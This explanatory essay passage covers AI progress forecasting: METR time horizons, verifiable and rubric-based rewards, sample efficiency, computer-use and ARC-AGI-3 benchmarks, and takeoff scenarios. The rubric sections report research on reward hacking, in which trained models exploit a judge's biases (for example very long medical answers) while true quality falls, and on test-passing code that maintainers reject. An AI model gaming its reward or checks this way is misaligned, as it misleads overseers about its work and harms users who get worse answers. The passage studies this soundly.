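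### Other domains and messier work

METR's software tasks are a favourable case for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of human time. Horizons for mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were similar to those for METR's tasks, at roughly one to several hours. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. If horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. Horizons for self-driving cars grew much more slowly, doubling less than once a year.

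A task's length is not always a good measure of its difficulty. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, each doubling of task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. A time horizon means little on such a benchmark, because a model may fail at a short task and succeed at a long one.

METR's suite also leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Programs score all the answers, no other agents compete or cooperate with the model, and few tasks punish mistakes or require it to use limited resources carefully. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since knowing how fast models improve at checkable software work helps us estimate how soon they could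 do more of it. But his criticism is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon could replace an employee for a week.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by rating tasks for messiness, using features such as changing conditions and mistakes that are hard to undo. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the result doesn't cover work that people have to judge. METR's November update included some of that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

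How long a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix the same problems. A task that takes a skilled outsider eight hours may therefore take an insider less than two. This may explain part of the gap between METR's figures and horizons on developers' own research tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80% horizons on those tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

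### Practice on long tasks or transfer from short ones?

Practice on short tasks can help a model complete much longer ones. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If practice cuts the error rate to 0.5%, this rises to 138 steps, even if the model has never practised a task that long.

Hamilton's results fit this explanation. As models improved, k stayed near 0.6 while the risk of failure fell by a similar proportion at every stage of a task. If developers had mainly taught skills that matter only in long projects, such as keeping notes for later, the risk late in a task would probably have fallen more than the risk early on. Cost also limits how many week-long attempts a developer can run before each release, which suggests that much of the improvement came from transfer.

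But developers have been training on longer tasks too. By Ord's figures, DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the faster growth since 2024 to the expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL accounts for a large share of compute spending. The November doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show a slowdown yet. Developers increased the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of attempts in the same period, so the timing alone can't show how much of the growth came from practice on long tasks and how much from transfer.

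Some of the measured growth could also come from training on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* points out that, in an early version of the suite, only six tasks took people between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained on such contests could raise a model's measured horizon without making it better at long tasks in general.

Transfer to longer tasks probably also has limits. A commenter on *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing time horizons* argues that a model can generalize only from examples that are at least somewhat relevant. Many of the problems in a week of programming also occur in an hour of it, such as finding out why a test fails. But a year-long research programme involves some problems that rarely occur in an hour of work, such as deciding whether to abandon the original idea after six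 months of disappointing results.

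## Tasks without a reliable automatic check

Deciding whether to abandon a research idea is hard to learn partly because experts may disagree, even years later, about whether the decision was right. RLVR cannot train a model directly on such judgements, so developers have to reward some estimate of quality instead. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as 90% sure that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main doubt concerns tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

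### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, proposed the "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. For Wei, an ideal check has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
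- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons meets all five conditions. Nutrition is at the other extreme. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

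The law fits the rapid progress in Go, mathematics and programming. It also explains why it helps to write an answer key or a thorough set of tests first, since these make a task much easier to check. But Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check. As he notes, a benchmark that was hard to check could not easily become popular, so there are few such benchmarks to compare with.

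The law also has exceptions in both directions. A purchase from a live online shop and a proof of an open conjecture can both be easy to check but hard to train on, even though Wei equates being able to check solutions with being able to build a training environment. Wei limits the law to tasks that are "possible to solve", which doesn't help a forecaster much because nobody knows in advance which open problems meet that condition. In the other direction, reward models have greatly improved open-ended conversation, which no program can check.

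A task without an automatic check may also be similar to tasks that have one. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that a program can check directly from those that belong to a family with known answers, such as competition mathematics. A model can practise on the problems with known answers and then, if the skill transfers, attempt one whose answer nobody knows.

### Reward models and over-optimization

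Developers have four main substitutes for an automatic check:

| Substitute | What developers supply | Reward for an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | people's choices between pairs of answers | a score that predicts those choices |
| Rubric | a list of criteria and a model to judge them | the weighted share of criteria met |
| Self-judging | the task, sometimes with written principles | the model's verdict on its own work |
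| Likelihood | a good reference answer | how probable that answer becomes after the model's reasoning |

A reward model does not have to be large. In *Where and What to Reward?*, reward models with 3 and 4 billion weights produced slightly higher Arena-Hard scores than one with 8 billion, but lower AlpacaEval scores. The main weakness of reward models is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising during training while true quality stops improving or falls. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), researchers demonstrated this in 2023 by using a second, "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. Beyond a certain point, more training against the first model lowered the gold score.

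*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Grading can be biased, for example toward long or flattering answers. Early in training, a model can often raise its score by giving better answers. Once it becomes harder to improve the answers, exploiting the bias may be the easier way to raise the score further.

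Random errors in the judge's scores would not by themselves make quality fall. Suppose the quality of a model's attempts and the noise in their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the scores have no bias. An attempt that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, 1.5 points better than average, so the score overstates a real improvement. Quality falls below its starting level only if the changes that raise the score also make the answer worse, for instance by burying urgent advice under pages of extra material.

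### Rubrics scored by another model

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. Another model judges whether each criterion i is met (s_i = 1) or not (s_i = 0), and the usual reward is

R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of the criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct answer. Wing VC reports that the data company Scale AI achieved a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with having a model grade each answer as a whole. A survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), also describes work in which a mixture of rubrics and automatic checks did better than either alone.

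*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on WritingBench from 49.2 to 64.6. In medicine, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. But appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, fell by more than half, from 54.1 to 26.0.

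The researchers then repeated the training and tracked appropriateness on 300 questions. They compared the usual sum with a version that grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group:

| Point in training | Appropriateness, usual sum | Appropriateness, grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Step 50 | 35.9 | 50.3 |
| End | 23.8 | 35.3 |

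Rubric scores are usually a sum, so an answer can make up for missing a crucial criterion by meeting easy ones. For example, a rubric might have five criteria on urgent care and five on home care, all with equal weight. An answer that meets all of them except the advice to call an ambulance scores 0.9, while one that meets every urgent care criterion but omits home care scores only 0.5. If each group earns credit only when all its criteria are met, both answers score 0.5. Grouping removes the first answer's advantage but still lets one group compensate for another, which may be why appropriateness kept falling.

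The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. But making answers 42% shorter barely raised appropriateness. A penalty for drifting from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to nearly stop the learning. Training a model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data did not cause the problem.

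The trained model may not have become worse in every respect. The untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what the detailed criteria required, and the judges were AI models rather than doctors. On a similar measure, quality fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

A weak judge causes further trouble because training steers a model towards the answers that the judge gets wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same medical rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one, and compared both judges' verdicts with those of three frontier models. Before training, the weak judge agreed with this panel on 83% of criteria. Among criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39%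 to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

HealthBench scores showed the same problem. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score was still improving when training ended. But frontier models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers even to those from the model trained with the strong judge. A better judge can't make up for important faults that the rubric leaves out.

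Developers who notice the damage can limit it by stopping training early. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the answers every 20 training steps, and uses the gap between its scores and the training judge's to detect over-optimization. It also varies the rubric by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step.

### A model judging its own work

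Using the model as its own judge is cheap and requires no human ratings. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses to train Claude, similarly replaces much of the human feedback with AI feedback guided by written principles. Self-judging can work when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model may spot a repeated number in its own incorrect Sudoku solution. It works less well when the model lacks the information it needs, such as the result of a diet trial that nobody has run.

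A model may also miss its mistakes for the same reason it made them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers indirect evidence that a judge's independence matters. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller loss of quality than an unrelated judge. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that the unrelated judge failed, up from about a quarter before training. The model in training came from a different family than its judge, and a model that grades itself would be even less independent.

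A model's own probabilities may be safer to use as a warning than as a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. A shrinking gap suggests that the model has learned to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. With the weak judge, a developer could have used it to stop training at about the right time. But if the measure were used as the reward, the model might learn to exploit it too.

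### Learning from a reference answer

Many hard-to-check tasks come with good examples, such as published proofs. JEPO, a method that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, uses the examples directly:

1. The model writes several lines of reasoning (c) about a question (x).
2. The algorithm calculates how probable the model finds the reference answer (a*) after each one.
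3. It reinforces the reasoning that makes a* more probable, and also trains the model to produce a* after that reasoning.

The goal is to raise the overall probability of the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning that the model might write. This is hard to optimize directly, so the simplest version of JEPO maximizes a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of that probability:

E_c[log π(a*|x, c)] ≤ log E_c[π(a*|x, c)]

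Here π(a*|x, c) is the probability of the reference answer given the question and the reasoning. If two lines of reasoning give it probabilities of 50% and 2%, the average of the logarithms is −2.30, while the logarithm of the average is −1.35. The simple version averages the logarithms, so it penalizes one bad attempt severely even if the other was good. Averaging the probabilities of several attempts before taking the logarithm performed better in the experiments.

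JEPO matched RLVR on held-out mathematics problems with short answers. Tang and colleagues then used a dataset in which at least 40% of the answers could not be checked by a program. RLVR improved slightly faster when only the program marked the test, but JEPO finished slightly ahead when a language model also accepted equivalent answers. RLVR also got better at the uncheckable problems, a modest case of transfer. For proofs, JEPO raised the probability of the test set's reference proofs more than ordinary training on proofs did. But Tang and colleagues did not grade any new proofs, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at proving theorems.

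JEPO avoids using a judge that the model can exploit, but it needs a reference answer that someone has already written. A correct proof that uses a different approach from the reference, or an answer that improves on it, may earn little reward. The method is therefore better suited to training models to match existing expertise than to exceed it.

### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, poor work can pass an automatic check. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, runs tests on each proposed code change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the test results with project maintainers' judgement. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024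 and September 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. If maintainers would accept an AI's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After the adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

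The tests measure only part of what maintainers want. As the blogger Alperen Keles points out, two people asked to test the same system would probably write different tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests written for one fix may reject other valid solutions. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked for such errors, so overly strict tests can't explain much of the gap.

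METR does not interpret the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment. The newer Claude models also wrote better code than the older ones. Maintainers' scores seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level and mostly disappeared when METR compared only models that were the best of their time. The study is stronger evidence that test scores overstate useful work than that the gap is growing.

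### Proving theorems and choosing questions

Mathematics has the most reliable checks, but they apply only once someone has stated what to prove. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Ord argues that deciding what to ask and opening new fields are deeper parts of the subject, and that there is very little evidence that AI can do either well. More statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that proved each true one in a microsecond would almost never reach an interesting theorem, so mathematicians must somehow find good questions without looking through the bad ones. No benchmark measures this ability, and no automatic check can reward it.

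Creating a new field is even harder to reward, because it changes which questions people can ask. Before the 17th century, mathematicians had no language for stating probability problems. Ord also notes that someone could have explained the basic ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

He adds that even an automatic judge of interesting questions would not be enough, since there are too many candidates to judge. But a developer could use such a judge as a reward model to train a model to write better questions, without checking every possible one. The quality of the judge is a more serious problem, because mathematicians may take decades to recognize a fruitful question, and a model trained on their first impressions might learn to imitate fashionable ones.

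The main reply to Ord is that solving problems people have posed is already enormously valuable. Ord largely agrees, and expects AI-discovered proofs to be an important part of research even if progress stops soon. He cites the well-known Unit Distance Conjecture, which AI disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. People had already posed that problem, so the result supports the reply without contradicting his claim about questions. Many goals in AI research are also well defined, so an AI that could only pursue goals set by people might still speed up that research a great deal, though people would have to keep finding worthwhile goals.

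## Learning from little experience

Models trained with current methods learn little from each attempt, so they need a huge number of attempts, which nobody can supply for some tasks. If each research project took a year and a model could try it only once, the model would learn little from even a perfect evaluation of the finished work. Progress on such tasks depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt.

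### How much data people and models use

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. By these estimates, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used 50,000 times as many as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion has used a million times as many.

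These ratios are very rough because they depend on what counts as data. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if sights and sounds count, which would shrink the ratio to somewhere between 100 and 20,000. He doubts that sensory data explains much of the gap, since blind and deaf people develop the same general intelligence with far less of it. Models also learn more than any one person, including dozens of languages and the tax law of many countries, so part of the extra data goes toward that extra knowledge.

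But the gap is also large for individual skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. However, a driverless taxi has to meet a stricter standard than a learner.

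Patel argues that evolution can't have given people the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes while frontier models take up terabytes, so genes can't contain a trained brain. Evolution could still have found a very good learning algorithm, which would be a reason to think that AI developers can find a better one than they use now.

Larger models learn more from the same text, but the pretraining law limits how much this can help. Even an infinitely large model would need about a quarter of Chinchilla's text to reach the same loss:

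(0.163 / (0.163 + 0.083))^(1/0.28) ≈ 0.23

The numerator is Chinchilla's text term, and the denominator is the value that term could rise to if the size term were zero. Patel starts from a model that balances size and text as the formula recommends, and gets a roughly tenfold saving. Neither figure is close to 50,000.

### Learning in the weights and within a session

These comparisons concern learning during training, which changes a model's weights. Models also learn within a session, while their weights stay fixed. If a user explains a company's expense rules at the start of a conversation, the model can apply them an hour later. One explanation is often enough, so learning within a session is far more sample-efficient than training.

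Learning within a session works well partly because the model keeps so much detail. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token it reads during a session. Its weights amount to 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. But after about 440,000 tokens, a session's stored results take up more memory than the weights, and the model normally loses them when the session ends.

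### Why replay matters

In June 2026, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that current methods can make much progress on a task only if it can be replayed as well as checked. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model trained with GRPO can try it hundreds or thousands of times. Those attempts are most informative when they start from the same state, because the algorithm can then trace differences in the results to what the model did. If developers can't restart the task, the model has to learn from scarce real experience, and current training methods are bad at this.

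Patel's evidence was the slow progress in computer use, where tasks are easy to check but hard to replay on live websites. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the slow progress was "just a sort of temporary lapse".

The main test of computer use is now *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. Because of the replay problem, the new version uses copies of 31 websites, including email and banking services. Live sites block bots, change their layout and can't be reset to an earlier state.

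OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Full completion counts only the tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. If all checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that missed just one on every task would have a partial score of about 96% and a full-completion score of zero.

The June results come from the benchmark's own team. Most of the later ones come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a page that tracks published scores, and one comes from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

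| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | the benchmark's team, in June |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, as listed by Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, on its own page |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
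| GPT-6 Astra | — | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that run offline |

The two results for Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 percentage points, even though Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran the model both times. Small differences between models therefore mean little. But every later full-completion score is at least 10 points above June's best, so agents have probably improved a lot in a few months. They are also getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

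This fits Patel's prediction that computer use would progress quickly once developers had good copies of common websites, though the scores don't show whether practice on copies caused the improvement. The errors in June also suggest that replay is only part of the problem. Agents could usually operate the software, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed emails that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user. In the team's breakdown by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

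### Tasks that happen once

A developer can copy an online shop, but not the judge, witnesses and opposing lawyers in a court case. Nobody can rerun a trial with a different opening statement to see whether the verdict changes. Patel's other examples are building a business, trading at a profit and winning an election, which may take months or years to produce a result.

Learning from wins and losses alone is very slow. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two strategies takes 400 attempts at each, so a lawyer with ten cases a year would need 80 years to compare them, and the courts would have changed by then. Lawyers learn faster because they notice much more than the verdict, such as a question that seems to worry the judge. Patel concludes that AI, too, will have to learn from ambiguous evidence that no program can score.

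Ordinary jobs contain many smaller examples. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel argues that people are valuable because employers don't have to build a training pipeline for every small part of a job.

### The case that current methods are enough

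Inefficient training may not matter if enough people use the result, as Patel himself argues. Training a person who had to read every public software project to become a competent programmer would be absurd, because it would take most of a lifetime and produce one worker. But if teaching a model a skill cost $100 million and the model used it in a billion sessions, the cost would be 10 cents per session. The argument is weaker for knowledge that only one employer needs, such as who at a particular hospital can approve an urgent purchase.

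A model could learn that kind of thing within a session. In a post reproduced on Backlist, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, agrees that the million-fold gap is real but says it measures "the wrong loop". New employees often need six months to become productive, and a large enough context window, the text a model can take into account at once, might hold all six months. However, Patel notes Amodei's remark that models may do worse with contexts longer than those they trained on. Skill at learning over an hour may therefore not extend to six months without practice at that length.

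AI could also build the missing simulators. A model that programs well can copy websites, and rebuilding a complicated application is also useful coding practice. Patel considers a more speculative version that he calls dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of its user's work, practises in it and updates its weights. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of real play on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for just as long, because it played dozens of simulated games for every real step.

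But a simulation can teach only what its builder knows or can work out. A simulated jury might help a model practise cross-examination without showing how real jurors will react to a new kind of evidence. Even office work is still difficult to simulate. When the OSWorld 2.0 team asked a language model to propose tasks, the proposals often had unrealistic files, unrelated steps and loopholes in the scoring.

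In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers which technical obstacle would best explain why superintelligence still did not exist in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that the gap between simulation and reality would have persisted and continual learning would have remained unsolved. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.

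### Evidence from unfamiliar games

If models are getting better at learning within a session, they should do better in unfamiliar situations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small puzzle games. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this in harder levels. ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of ten people finished it on their first encounter.

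The score for a completed level depends on the number of actions:

score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human tester took, and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more.

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All three models used a minimal harness (the software that connects a model to the game) with no game-specific help, though ARC Prize may have changed some details over the six months.

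ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people take, so any level it completes scores at least about 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% therefore completed very few levels. A model that completed every level with about 26% more actions than people take would score 62.7%.

Much of what had looked like an inability to learn was loss of memory. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its private reasoning between moves and summarized long histories. In another run with that harness, it took fewer actions than the typical tester on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says many people wrongly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the minimal harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes raised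 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%.

This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from about as few actions as a person needs. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. But the score doesn't count the computation behind each action. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 per game, compared with about $13 for human testers.

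The games are also much simpler than most work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said they make the same demands on an agent as real-world tasks, but in September ARC Prize acknowledged that the games' fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. Most of the games take people only a few minutes, so success in them is weak evidence that a model could learn a company's habits over half a year.

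Training on similar games could explain part of the improvement. ARC Prize had warned about this and suspects it happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. Anthropic hasn't explained July's jump, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. If developers trained on thousands of similar games, the models' quick learning during the test depended on extensive practice beforehand, which would be harder to arrange for court cases.

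### Continual learning

A model that has mastered one of these games normally starts from scratch the next time. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience gained after deployment. The simplest approach saves notes and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory files, summaries and long contexts will make this quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Patel doubts that notes can pass on new skills. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and leave notes for the next beginner.

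Updating the weights from a few examples has worked in narrow settings. The winners of ARC Prize's 2025 competition used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it works on the test puzzles. They combined this with synthetic data, and their model, with only 4 billion weights, reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. Commercial products can also learn from use when their users all want the same thing. The code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on whether users accept its edits. A single firm's work provides far too little data for that method.

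On-policy self-distillation, which researchers discussed widely in 2026, tries to learn more from each session:

1. A model works on a project and builds up a long context (c). With that context, it acts as the teacher.
2. The same model without the context, the student, attempts a task (x) and writes an answer (y).
3. At every token, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the two assign to the next token, and moves the student's closer to the teacher's.

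One way to write the quantity that training minimizes is

Σ_t D_KL(π_student(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(·|x, c, y_<t))

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. Suppose the teacher has learned that a client rejects invoices without a project number. It gives a high probability to asking for the number, and the student learns to ask without having to memorize the whole conversation. Every token provides feedback, and no automatic check is necessary. But the student will learn the teacher's mistaken lessons just as readily.

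*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that lasting updates to the weights may be closer to practical use than most people assume, which could shorten the path to general AI. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, argue that the cost of such updates rises with a model's generality, which favours many specialized models. This affects the breadth of takeoff, because a single model that could absorb the lessons of all its users might improve in many fields at once, whereas specialized models would improve separately.

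### The case for a different learning algorithm

Some researchers think these methods only work around a deeper problem. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. He thinks they lack a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. His proposed design, JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what will happen instead of every word or pixel. Similarly, a driver needs to know that the car ahead will brake, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. A robot using one version of JEPA learned to move objects it had never seen. So far, planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

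Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks developers need new ideas as well as more compute.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, studies how someone might reproduce the brain's ability to found companies and invent science from scratch. He says in Doom Debates' *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* that he expects reinforcement learning outside language models to become more important. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model with fixed weights cannot imitate a learner whose weights change over millions of steps. Such a model would have to hold everything the learner had learned in its temporary memory. A commenter suggests that a model could learn something in context, train it into the weights and repeat,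 much as self-distillation does. Nobody has shown that repeated rounds can build a new field of knowledge.

### Byrnes's later, more sudden takeoff

Byrnes expects language models to plateau (Liron and Byrnes, 2025, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*). If they do, takeoff would have to wait for a new algorithm. Byrnes thinks that once someone found it, events could resemble the old "foom" scenario. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes this scenario as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little compute.

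Takeoff could be sudden if a new algorithm learned as well as the brain does from modest amounts of data. Such an algorithm might need far less compute than today's training. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A system that learned mainly from its own experience would lack that advantage, and might look like a toy until it learned nearly as well as a person. Without a long period of useful but limited systems beforehand, the world would have little warning. Developers could then run many fast copies in data centres they already had.

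One objection is that the plateau has not appeared, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons both rose quickly in 2026. A plateau could still come on tasks that require months of learning. O'Neill thinks the main uncertainty is how far current methods are from the best possible learner on a chip. If the distance is small, a new algorithm would not bring a large improvement.

Language models might also help to find the new algorithm. Developers plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel later forecast expert-level AI in every field by 2030 based on the same sequence. If the plan worked, the algorithm would arrive sooner and in a world that already had very capable AI, so the jump would be smaller. Developers could also combine early versions of the algorithm with language models, making those versions useful before they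 could do everything a person can.

Finally, a learner that needs fewer experiences still has to wait for each one. Copies of an efficient learner could share what they learned from a thousand different businesses, but each result would still take just as long to arrive. Byrnes's scenario is therefore most plausible for abilities that a system can acquire from existing records, quick experiments and accurate simulations.

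## The feedback loop behind takeoff forecasts

In Byrnes's scenario, takeoff begins only after someone finds a new learning algorithm. Most takeoff forecasts instead start with AI systems that gradually take over AI research, including the search for better algorithms. Chan and colleagues treat these systems as a growing research workforce. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends largely on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

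The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that leading developers now employ. OpenAI has enough compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens in an attempt of up to eight hours at an AI research task. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, which Chan and colleagues consider uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction. Ord's guess that o3 wrote a million tokens on a 90-minute task would give about two million. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

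### The growth model

Forecasters usually adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in the whole economy. A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles A. With research effort L, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

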